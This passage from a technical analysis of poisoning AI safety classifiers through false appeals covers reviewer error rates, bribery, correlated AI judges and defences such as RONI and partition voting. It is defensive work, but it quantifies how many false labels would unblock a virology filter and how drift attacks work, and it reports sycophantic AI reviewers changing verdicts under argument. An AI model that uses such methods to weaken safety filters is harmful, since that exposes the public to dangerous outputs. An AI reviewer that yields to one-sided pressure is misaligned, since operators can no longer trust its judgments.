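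Platforms use the two parts very unequally. Maynard counted 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints at very large platforms in the second half of 2025, but only 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube accounted for 92% of the complaint suspensions. It decided about 7 million complaints in that period, so it reported roughly one suspension for every five complaints. That rate is surprisingly high for a measure against frequent abuse, and may partly reflect how YouTube counts.

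Article 23 works best against one person who appeals everything. An attacker with 2,500 accounts that each file two plausible complaints would probably avoid it, because no account complains often and no complaint is obviously baseless. Platforms also issue very few suspensions for baseless notices, which suggests that the rule does little against feedback weaponization, though they may deal with false reporters in other ways.

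The rule can hurt people whom a classifier keeps misjudging. If reviewers share the classifier's mistake, they will reject one valid complaint after another, and the platform may eventually stop reading that person's complaints. An operator that only wants to protect its training data can instead leave a suspicious person's reports out of training while still answering their appeals.

### Honest groups that look coordinated

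A single classifier error can produce a wave of complaints that looks like an attack. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with most biology questions blocked, it expected to frustrate legitimate biology users. Many of them would have had the same complaint in the same week, some from new accounts opened to try the model and others from a shared laboratory network. Controls based on account age, linked accounts or bursts of reports could each have discounted their complaints when the classifier was making the most mistakes.

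An operator can often tell whether a jump in complaints comes from its own filter changes or from a campaign, because it knows what it changed. If complaints about biology jump the day after it tightens the biology filter, the change is the more likely cause. A jump when nothing has changed gives it more reason to suspect a campaign, though a news event or a new university term could also explain the rise.

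While the operator holds such a wave back, someone who knows biology can read a random sample of the complaints. If most of them are right, the operator should fix the error even if some of the accounts are fake. But an attacker may wait for a real error and add false reports about dangerous pathogens to the honest ones about proteins. A good result in the sample would therefore justify unblocking only the kinds of questions the expert had read, not everything in the wave.

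## Reviewing appeals before they become labels

Controls on accounts reduce the number of false appeals that reach a reviewer, but some will still get through. The harm they do depends on how often reviewers grant them and whether the operator trains on the results. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels videos as clickbait, sexually suggestive or poor quality, and uses the labels to train the models that moderate the platform. When an appeal leads TikTok to correct a label, the corrected label goes back into training.

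### How review errors become wrong labels

Suppose reviewers decide 10,000 appeals, of which 3,000 are justified, and they are right 95% of the time. They correctly overturn 2,850 decisions and mistakenly overturn 350 of the other 7,000. If the operator then labels the content in all 3,200 successful appeals "harmless", 11% of the new labels are wrong. This is about twice the reviewers' 5% error rate, because most appeals are unjustified.

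Now an attacker adds 5,000 false appeals, all on one topic. Reviewers reject 4,750 of them and wrongly grant 250, which raises the share of wrong labels to 17%. The share is much higher on the targeted topic. If only 100 of the honest appeals concerned that topic, reviewers would have granted about 32 without the attack. With it, they grant about 282, and 90% of those are wrong. An operator that checked a random sample of all its new labels would find the 17% error rate but could easily miss that the extra errors were concentrated on one topic.

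Training on the rejected appeals too can help, because the campaign then supplies 4,750 correct "harmful" labels on the topic along with the 250 wrong labels. This only works if the reviewers judged the content, since an appeal they rejected for missing a deadline is no evidence of harm.

### Two reviewers who must agree

The operator could require two reviewers to agree before it overturns a decision. If their errors are independent, the chance that both grant the same false appeal is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so wrong overturns would fall from 250 to about 12.

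But reviewers may make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 200 of the 250 false appeals succeeded because they came with an explanation that would persuade almost anyone, and the other 50 because a reviewer was careless. A second reviewer who reads the same explanations will catch nearly all the careless mistakes and none of the 200. The table compares these cases, assuming errors on honest appeals are independent in every case.

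| Review | Overturns | Wrong | Share wrong | Share wrong on the attacked topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no campaign | 3,200 | 350 | 11% | 11% |
| One reviewer, 5,000 false appeals | 3,450 | 600 | 17% | 90% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 2,738 | 30 | 1% | 32% |
| Two reviewers, same explanations believed | 2,925 | 218 | 7% | 88% |

If both reviewers make the same mistakes, the second makes almost no difference on the attacked topic. Even if their mistakes are independent, about a third of that topic's new labels are wrong, because it gets so few honest appeals.

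Requiring agreement also nearly doubles the number of justified appeals that fail, from 150 to about 290. TikTok has two people separately label each sexually suggestive video and brings in a third if they disagree. If errors are independent, a tie-breaker in the example would let through about 36 false appeals instead of 12, but about 270 more justified appeals would succeed. An operator could use the tie-breaker to decide whether the user gets access back, and still create a training label only when the first two reviewers agree.

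A second reviewer is much less useful if they know what the first one decided. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a European study of examiners who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. The bias was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study used real cases whose true answers nobody knew, so it doesn't show whether the blind examiners were right more often, but it does show that agreement between two people means little if one has seen the other's answer.

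An operator that requires both reviewers to agree needs a second opinion only on the 3,450 appeals that the first reviewer granted, not on all 15,000. But it also has to send second reviewers some rejected appeals, because they could work out the first decision if they received only granted ones.

### Labelling without the appellant's argument

An operator can have one person read the appeal and decide whether to restore access, and another choose the training label after seeing only the blocked content and the rules. That way, a persuasive explanation in the appeal can't mislead the person choosing the label. The classifier doesn't see the explanation either, so the label shouldn't depend on it.

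Irrelevant information can change even an expert's reading of physical evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. The researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

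Sometimes the explanation contains something the reviewer needs, such as the meaning of a slang word. *Biased and Biasing* describes how forensic scientists handle this with linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner starts with the evidence and only later receives the information most likely to bias them. A reviewer could likewise record a label from the content alone, then read the appeal and record whether it changed their mind. If many labels on one topic change only after reviewers read the appeals, someone should look at what the appeals have in common.

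The same order works for advice from an AI model. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled text in several languages and saw a model's answers only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly because the annotators and the model had disagreed. The model's answers revealed some examples that the annotators had overlooked, without influencing their initial labels.

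Even when the appeal is hidden, a reviewer of chatbot requests still sees text the attacker wrote, because the attacker also wrote the blocked request. That text can include a false claim about who is asking and why, and the reviewer has to read the request because the classifier does. The label should depend on whether the operator would want to answer that text from a stranger whose claims it can't check.

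### Test cases and reliability estimates

An operator can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Suppose each reviewer gets 20 planted harmful cases, and the operator investigates anyone who marks four or more of them "harmless". A reviewer with a 5% error rate would trigger this check less than 2% of the time, and one with a 30% error rate would trigger it about 89% of the time.

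Planted tests can also make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the items in a widely used commercial test. According to Scurich and Albright, the president of the company that makes the test admitted to commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In 2023 the company included three bullets that looked like possible matches but came from another gun, and examiners wrongly declared a match 19% of the time. Test cases for reviewers should therefore be as hard as the appeals an attacker would send, and reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them as tests.

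It is also safer to test reviewers on cases that subject experts have settled in advance than to treat the reviewers' majority view as the right answer. In the 2023 test, none of the bullets matched, but the company accepted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common response. If an operator relies on the majority view, a mistake that most reviewers share will count as correct, and the few who avoid it will look unreliable.

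When there are too few cases with known answers, an operator can estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable. Applied to appeals, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
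2. For each reviewer, count how often they marked provisionally harmful items "harmless" and provisionally harmless items "harmful".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmless, so that reliable reviewers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation page calls step 2 the M-step, for "maximization", and step 3 the E-step, for "expectation".

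For example, suppose 30% of appealed items are harmless. Two reviewers mark an item "harmless" and a third marks it "harmful". According to the current estimates, the first two correctly recognise 90% of harmless items but also mark 40% of harmful ones "harmless". The third is right 95% of the time on both. The two possibilities then have these weights:

harmless: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.012

harmful: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.106

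The probability that the item is harmless is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.106), or about 10%, so the method outputs the third reviewer's label rather than the majority's.

The method needs several people to have judged the same items, and it assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. If most reviewers believe the same false explanation, their agreement will raise their estimated accuracy and lower that of anyone who disagreed. An overall error rate can also hide a problem on one topic. If a reviewer handles 1,000 appeals and wrongly grants 20 on virology, those mistakes add only two percentage points to their overall error rate, so the operator should estimate reliability separately for its most dangerous topics.

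Reviewers can disagree through no fault of their own. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had two research assistants count the separate arguments in 50 legal submissions, and their counts matched for only one. One assistant had understood "argument" more broadly than the other, so better instructions would have helped more than more care.

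### Bribed reviewers and stolen logins

An attacker may find it easier to bribe a reviewer than to persuade one. In 2022, TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the past year. They were accused of improperly taking over users' accounts, in some cases for bribes. The contractors included security guards with access to an internal system for helping users. SiliconANGLE (2022) described an Instagram model who paid a company $7,000 to restore her account, and the company then paid someone inside Meta. These cases concerned access to accounts, not training labels, but a worker who takes bribes to grant access might also take them to change labels.

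Random assignment limits how many false appeals a bribed reviewer can approve. Suppose one of 50 reviewers takes bribes and an attacker sends the 5,000 false appeals. If reviewers could choose their own cases, the bribed one could approve as many as time allowed. With random assignment, that reviewer gets about 100 and grants them all, while the other 49 wrongly grant about 245, for a total of about 345. If two randomly chosen reviewers must agree, the bribed one gets about 200 appeals, but the honest partners reject all but about 10 of them. Another 12 or so get past two honest reviewers, so about 22 succeed in total.

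Planted test cases are weaker against bribery than against carelessness, because a bribed reviewer can judge every other case correctly and make an exception only for the attacker's topic, or for appeals that carry an agreed signal. Comparing reviewers who handle randomly assigned cases on the same topic is more promising, because one who grants far more appeals than the others will stand out.

An intruder who steals a reviewer's login can do the same damage as a bribed reviewer. Physical security keys, which OpenAI requires for some vetted users, would also make reviewers' accounts harder to steal.

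If prevention fails, the operator needs provenance, a record of who submitted, reviewed and approved each correction, and when. The operator can then find every label a particular reviewer approved and, if that reviewer's login was stolen on a known date, limit the search to labels approved since then. The record also has to link each correction to any synthetic examples made from it. At the security company Sangfor, a pipeline turns about 30 confirmed failures into 4,000 training samples, so removing only the original 30 would leave the generated samples in place. If a model has already trained on the bad data, the operator must also retrain it or return to an earlier version.

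*Auto-Features* (2026), a project that labelled car advertisements, gives a small-scale example of such a withdrawal. An AI model relabelled 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its answers with those of 44 annotator identities. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human annotators scored 0.64 with one another, but two identities scored only 0.03 and 0.23 with the model. The researchers checked all 30 records from those two identities by hand, confirmed that both had misunderstood the task, and replaced their labels with the model's.

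Overall agreement between people and the model rose only from 0.687 to 0.693. Two very poor annotators had barely affected the average, so the researchers could find them only by knowing who had made each label. The original rule, which also required poor agreement with other people, had flagged nobody because too few annotators had labelled the same records.

### AI reviewers

Many companies now use AI for work that human reviewers used to do. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who appeal a ban by Meta's AI often have the appeal decided by AI too. Meta says its newer moderation systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, according to *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside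 English, and that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

In the example, 13% fewer mistakes would reduce the wrong overturns from 250 to about 218. This would be a modest improvement, and it assumes that the AI makes fewer mistakes of the kind that matters here, marking harmful content "harmless".

In Chen and colleagues' results, the rate of this mistake varied by topic. TikTok's best AI labeller combines a trained classifier with an AI agent that consults the guidelines and past examples when the classifier is unsure. It correctly labelled 96% of videos in a test for poor quality, 82% for sexually suggestive content and 78% for clickbait. It missed 5% of the poor-quality videos, the same error rate as in the example, but 25% of the sexually suggestive ones. A reviewer with a 25% miss rate would wrongly grant 1,250 of the 5,000 false appeals.

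People also do badly on such content. TikTok's human annotators had an F1 score of 0.730 on sexually suggestive videos and the best AI labeller had 0.813, although the two scores may come from different sets of videos. The 95% accuracy assumed in the example may therefore be too high for both human and AI reviewers when the rules are hard to apply.

AI labels are also much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech detectors for TikTok trained on human labels with ones trained on AI labels. For three of the four underlying models, detectors trained on 25,000 AI labels costing $29 beat those trained on $316 worth of human labels. But the detectors trained on AI labels made a larger share of their errors with over 90% confidence. The share was 11–30% with one AI labeller and 21–39% with another, compared with 2–14% with human labels. An operator that sends only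 uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss more of the mistakes. All four AI labellers tested also flagged too much content about border control, so switching between them would not have solved that problem.

#### Persuading an AI reviewer

Suttle and Lillis tested how easily an argument changes an AI model's verdict, using 15 hard legal cases in which real judges had disagreed. Each model first decided a case without any arguments, then again after reading an argument for the other side. The larger commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their verdict in 7–19% of trials. The other models, which were smaller or had publicly available weights, did so in 29–93%.

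Some of these changes were not due to persuasion, since the larger commercial models departed from their usual verdict in 3–11% of trials even without arguments. Not every change was a mistake, either, because the cases had no agreed answer. Newer models may also be harder to sway. Still, an appeal is a one-sided argument for changing a decision, so an operator should test its AI reviewer this way before relying on it.

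The way the operator presents the appeal can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11–18% of trials when given only the argument, but in 55–66% when the argument came as a reply to its own first decision. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often when the argument came as a reply, in 6–11% of trials instead of 17–19%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They found that giving the model arguments from both sides largely removed this effect. An operator could therefore have another model argue for keeping the block, or hide the appeal from the AI reviewer as it would from a human one.

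Another weakness of AI reviewers is that copies of the same model tend to respond alike. An explanation that fools one copy may work in most of a campaign's 5,000 appeals, even if the model is wrong on only 2% of honest ones. With fifty human reviewers, an explanation that fools one may fail with the next, because people differ in what they find convincing.

#### Several AI reviewers

Using several AI models helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had already given their answers, and Kohli took the majority as correct. The nine models often made the same errors. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information with the formula

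*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Dawid and Skene's method did not fix this, getting 70.7% of the items right compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Later in the year, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models with publicly available weights provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. It also found that differences in developer, prompt style or training seed did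 not explain away the shared errors.

If two reviewers with 5% error rates had errors as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's models, they would wrongly grant about 105 of the 5,000 false appeals, compared with 12 if their errors were independent and 250 with a single reviewer. The correlation could well be higher in a campaign designed around one persuasive explanation.

Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent as the AI panel, so it makes sense to combine the two, as TikTok does. When TikTok's AI labeller has low confidence about a clickbait video, a person labels it too. If the two labels disagree, a second person decides. Chen and colleagues considered replacing the people with more AI labellers, but found that the added labellers usually gave the same answer as the first. Under TikTok's rules, AI labels can't form a majority on their own when a video gets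 two reviews. To check quality, TikTok also samples the AI labels it accepts without human review, at the same rate as human labels.

### Using appeals only to find unclear rules

An operator can also learn from appeals without copying any label from them. It looks for topics where people often complain or reviewers disagree, then checks whether the written rule is unclear or wrong. If so, it rewrites the rule, creates new training examples that follow it and retrains the classifier.

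Chen and colleagues describe an unclear rule at TikTok. The company's AI labeller often misjudged one type of revealing clothing, which the guidelines defined in 26 words. TikTok wrote an expanded definition of nearly 1,000 words, with many examples, which the labeller uses in uncertain cases. Clarifying the rule is more useful than correcting individual labels, because people and models will keep making mistakes while the rule is unclear.

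Anthropic took a similar approach when it updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution. The new version describes harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting lab results or learning biology at school. Experts from inside and outside the company commented on it before Anthropic built the new training data. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier caused about 85% fewer fallbacks to a weaker model.

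That figure measures only how often the classifier blocks something, and a classifier that let through many harmful requests would also cause fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but its announcement gives no recall figure. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the update mostly affected everyday and clinical questions, where mistakes do less harm.

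Building the training data from rules prevents several kinds of poisoning. A false appeal can't become a wrong label, however many accounts an attacker has, so submission caps matter less. Fooling or bribing an appeal reviewer may restore one user's access, but it adds nothing to the training data. In the example, the 250 wrong overturns would not reach the classifier.

The operator gives up some useful information in return, because appeals show how real people phrase their questions and examples written from rules may miss this. The method is also slower than adding labels directly. Operators that need to respond within hours, as mail providers do, could not wait several weeks for every correction.

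An attacker's remaining route is to pressure the people who write the rules. Thousands of false complaints can make a topic look like an urgent problem, even if nobody copies their labels. Paying customers, managers with a launch date and researchers who want access can add honest pressure, and their arguments may be good. Anthropic points out that scientists who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that people who want to cause harm know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research. A real need and a false story can therefore sound the same to a rule writer.

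A bad rule could also do more damage than a bad label. If a rule wrongly allows one kind of request, the operator will produce many training examples with the same mistake. Reviewers who check those examples against the rule will find nothing wrong. Reliability estimates won't reveal the mistake either, because everyone will have applied the rule correctly.

A change to a rule is easier to examine than a few hundred wrong labels among thousands. It may be only a sentence long, and experts can read it and object before any training begins. The attacker has to persuade them that a whole class of requests is safe, which is harder than winning a single appeal. The operator can make this harder by checking a sample of the complaints behind each proposed change, recording who asked for the change, and giving the final decision to someone who isn't responsible for reducing complaints.

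## How wrong labels shift the classifier

If an operator trains directly on corrections, some of the labels will be wrong because reviewers make mistakes. Whether these wrong labels change what the classifier blocks depends mainly on how many correct examples on the same topic are in the training data and how much weight each correction gets.

### How many false labels it takes

Suppose one slice of the training data, such as questions about virology, holds 900 harmful examples and 100 harmless ones. A very simple classifier looks only at this slice and blocks a virology question if more than half of the examples are harmful. If an attacker adds *x* false "harmless" labels, the harmful share falls from 90% to

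900 / (1,000 + *x*).

This share falls to one half when *x* is 800, and the classifier stops blocking the topic. If the operator counts each correction four times as heavily as an ordinary example, the share is 900 / (1,000 + 4*x*), and 200 false labels are enough.

Corrections show where the current classifier fails, so operators have a reason to give them extra weight, as Gmail did with users' clicks. Generating synthetic examples from corrections also increases their weight. Sangfor's pipeline makes roughly 133 training samples from each confirmed failure, so six false corrections that the staff failed to catch would become about 800 samples.

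In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly granted 250 of 5,000 false appeals on one topic. At normal weight, those 250 labels would lower the harmful share only to 72%, but at fourfold weight they would be more than enough to unblock the topic. If the operator also trained on the 4,750 rejected appeals, with every label at normal weight, the share would rise to 94% and the campaign would have strengthened the filter.

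The number of false labels the attacker needs also depends on whether a correction adds a new example or relabels one already in the slice. Relabeling takes only 400 corrections, because each one removes a "harmful" label and adds a "harmless" one. A stricter threshold makes the attack harder. If the classifier blocks whenever the harmful share exceeds 30%, the attacker needs to add 2,000 false labels instead of 800.

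The size of the whole training set doesn't matter in this example. A slice with nine harmful examples and one harmless one needs only eight false labels, even if the classifier has learned from millions of examples on other topics.

### Models that learn across topics

A real neural network classifier uses the same internal features for many topics, so training examples about toxins or bacteria also affect how it scores a question about viruses. Correct labels on related topics can keep the virology score up, so the attacker may need more than 800 false labels. The false labels can also lower scores on the related topics, which does more harm but makes the attack easier to notice.

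Even so, an attacker can change a neural network's behaviour on one slice and leave the rest nearly intact. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested this with images, text and tables of personal data in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker could add training examples and had a separate set of similar data, but could not see the model's parameters or its training set. Adding 126 poisoned images made a classifier of everyday photographs wrong on 74% of one slice, while its accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. In a face recognition dataset, 29 poisoned images raised the error on one slice by 50%.

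Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can work for models that classify locally. One such model is *k*-nearest neighbours, which gives a new item the most common label among the *k* most similar training examples. The virology classifier in the example is also local, since it ignores every other topic. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the experiments suggest they can be local enough to be vulnerable.

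Some slices are much easier to poison than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed this on artificial data and on Adult, a standard dataset, using attacks that could choose both the examples and their labels. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one topic holds for another. It could poison a copy of its own classifier, as Kaspersky did, and test one topic at a time to see how many false labels each takes.

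### The limit on gradual drift

An attacker can gradually shift a filter that continually updates itself. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far an attacker can shift a filter that learns a running average.

The filter protects a web server by learning what normal requests look like. It represents each request as a point in space, averages the points to find a centre, and accepts a new request if it lies within a fixed radius of the centre. Each accepted request then pulls the centre slightly towards itself. The attacker wants the filter to accept a request outside this radius, so they send a series of requests just inside the edge on that side.

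Let *D* be how far the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, measured in radii, and let *n* be the fixed number of examples that the average represents. Each update moves the centre 1/*n* of the way towards the new point. A hostile point can lie at most one radius ahead of the current centre, so it moves the centre forward by at most 1/*n*. Honest points lie, on average, where the centre started, so an honest update moves the centre back by *D*/*n* on average. If a fraction *v* of the updates is hostile, the average change per update is

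(*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*) / *n*.

The centre stops advancing when this is zero, which happens at

*D* = *v* / (1 − *v*).

The drift's limit, measured in radii, equals the number of hostile updates for each honest one. At 20% hostile updates, the drift settles at 0.25 radii, and at 50% it settles at 1. The attacker can't get further by continuing for longer. Averaging over more examples (a larger *n*) slows the drift but doesn't change where it stops. With *n* at 1,000 and 20% hostile updates, the centre covers half the distance to the limit after about 870 updates.

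The result depends on several assumptions, all of which Kloft and Laskov state:

- Each update has the same independent chance *v* of being hostile.
- Honest points come independently from a distribution that doesn't change. They average out at the original centre, and all lie within one radius of it.
- The filter rejects any hostile point more than one radius from the current centre.
- The filter accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved.

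Kloft and Laskov call the last assumption "rather artificial" and go on to drop it. Once the centre moves, the filter starts to reject honest points on the far side, which would have pulled it back. The attacker's share of the accepted updates then grows, and the drift can speed up. To prevent this, the operator stops learning and restores a safe version if the filter rejects more than a fraction α of honest requests. The limit becomes

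(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α)).

With 20% hostile updates and α at 0.5%, this is about 0.256, hardly more than before.

If every update is hostile, the limit disappears and the centre moves one full radius for every *n* hostile points. A filter that keeps all its old data is much harder to move. If it starts with 1,000 examples, shifting it by three radii takes at least 19,000 hostile points, compared with 3,000 for one that averages over a fixed number of examples. But it also adapts more and more slowly to real changes, and the purpose of retraining is to keep up with those changes.

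Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on recorded web traffic and 20 types of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated campaign failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

A safety classifier that learns from appeals breaks some of these assumptions. In the web filter, honest traffic pulls the centre back, but honest appeals push a classifier in the same direction as false ones. Rejected appeals or expert-labelled harmful examples have to pull it back. Kloft and Laskov's alarm would also miss the problem, because a classifier loosened by an attacker blocks fewer honest requests. The operator would have to watch for missed harmful requests instead.

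On a single topic, the hostile share can also be too high for the formula, which stops applying once the centre has moved more than two radii. Beyond that distance, the filter rejects every honest point, so none can pull the centre back. For the 250 wrong and 32 correct overturns in the earlier example, the formula would give a drift of 7.8 radii, which is past this limit.

### The SpamBayes experiments

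Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source Bayesian email filter with more than 700,000 downloads. If *a* is the share of spam messages that contain a word and *b* is the share of good messages that do, the word's basic score is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

A word score near 1 indicates spam. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of words that are rare in its training data, then combines the scores of the most informative words to label the email "spam", "good" or "unsure".

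The attackers sent spam emails that each contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labelled the emails as spam, but training on them taught the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 10,000 ordinary training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails (1% of the messages) made the filter unusable. When the attackers used common words from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail.

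Rare words are the easiest to shift because, as with the small slice, the attacker has fewer honest examples to outweigh. If a word appears in 50 of the 5,000 spam messages and 250 of the 5,000 good ones, its basic score is 0.17. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises the score to 0.37, which still points to good mail. A word that appears in only 5 spam messages and 25 good ones starts with the same score, but the same attack raises it to 0.81.

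The 1% figure understates the attack's size. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the attack emails were 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. This also explains why Graham-Cumming's attack, with one made-up word per message, needed so many more messages. People's requests to a chatbot are usually much shorter than these emails, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to safety classifiers.

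The attack also made the filter block good mail. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the filter's owner would label all the attacker's mail "spam", so the attacker could only make the filter stricter. They suggest that a spammer might still benefit, because people who keep losing good mail may turn the filter off. An AI company could face similar pressure if an attacker made its classifier block many harmless requests.

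Attackers who can get their mail labelled "good" can loosen the filter directly. Nelson and colleagues expected such attacks to be more powerful, and their follow-up, *Misleading Learners* (2009), demonstrated one that put spam in the victim's inbox. Nelson calls this a pseudospam attack in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). A successful false appeal also gets an attacker a "good" label. The 1% result is therefore good evidence that a small share of the training data can ruin a filter, but it doesn't measure how many false appeals would loosen one.

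### Rejecting examples that reduce accuracy

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures what each new example does to the filter before adding it to the training data:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from an existing pool of labelled mail for training, and another 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
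3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new message if it makes the filter much worse.

The small training set is deliberate. One message among 20 has a measurable effect, whereas one among 10,000 usually doesn't.

RONI caught every email in the attack that used ordinary words, without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Each attack email reduced the number of good messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cutoff between the two values separated them.

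RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack emails contain words that the attacker expects in the bid. These emails barely affect how the filter treats other mail, so testing it on that mail doesn't reveal the attack. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

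A campaign to unblock one topic would be just as hard to detect. If one in 1,000 test examples concerns virology, RONI's five test sets have a 78% chance of containing no virology examples. The operator can build a separate test set for virology, but would need experts to label it. The operator can also test the corrections from one group of accounts together, since 250 false labels will have a clearer effect than one.

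RONI can also reject honest corrections, because it depends on the quality of its trusted examples on the topic in question. Suppose those examples include harmless questions about proteins that someone wrongly labelled "harmful". A valid correction will then make the classifier disagree with those labels, and RONI will count this as damage.

Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence, which resets the filter's thresholds after training. This helps if the attack raises the scores of spam and good mail alike, because the spam may still score higher. The filter stopped marking good mail as spam, but it became unsure about almost all real spam, even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages. Resetting a threshold for all content would do little against an attack that moves the scores on one topic.

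Another kind of defence, which needs no trusted examples, trains a model, removes the examples that fit it worst, and repeats until the results settle. Jagielski and colleagues tested two such methods, TRIM and ILTM, and found they had limited success against attacks on a single slice. The virology example suggests why. If the attacker adds 500 false labels, the slice has 900 "harmful" labels and 600 "harmless" ones. The "harmless" examples fit worst, so the defence would tend to remove the 100 honest ones along with the false ones. If the attacker adds 900, the "harmless" labels are in the majority, and the defence would start removing the correct "harmful" examples.

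### Splitting the data among models that vote

Instead of trying to find the bad examples, an operator can limit how much of the system each one can affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that comes with a proof:

1. Use a fixed formula, called a hash function, to assign each training example to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself.
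2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all *k* models vote on each new input, and use the most common answer.

An attacker who adds one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a request, and 40 vote to block it. Each corrupted part can at worst turn one "block" vote into an "allow" vote, which narrows the gap by two, so 15 corrupted parts can at worst tie the vote at 25 to 25. The decision therefore survives any 15 corrupted parts if the operator treats a tie as a block, but only 14 if a tie lets the request through.

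The proof holds regardless of what the attacker writes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the training data. Kaspersky's date marker was such a trigger.

The guarantee is small, though, because one bad example could in theory corrupt a whole part. It covers 15 false labels in this example, and a campaign with 250 would reach nearly all 50 parts. Splitting the data also makes each model less accurate, as Levine and Feizi's results show:

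| Images to classify | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Everyday photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The last column counts only images that the vote also classifies correctly. Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the operator can split the data into thousands of parts. On photographs, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank.

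Models that share trustworthy data do much better. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need splitting. With 1,000 parts, the vote classified 89% of the photographs correctly, and half of its classifications withstood 392 changed labels. This version doesn't fit appeals exactly, because someone who files an appeal writes the request as well as proposing the label. But an operator could get a similar benefit by starting every model from the same language model, as long as attackers had no influence over that model's training.

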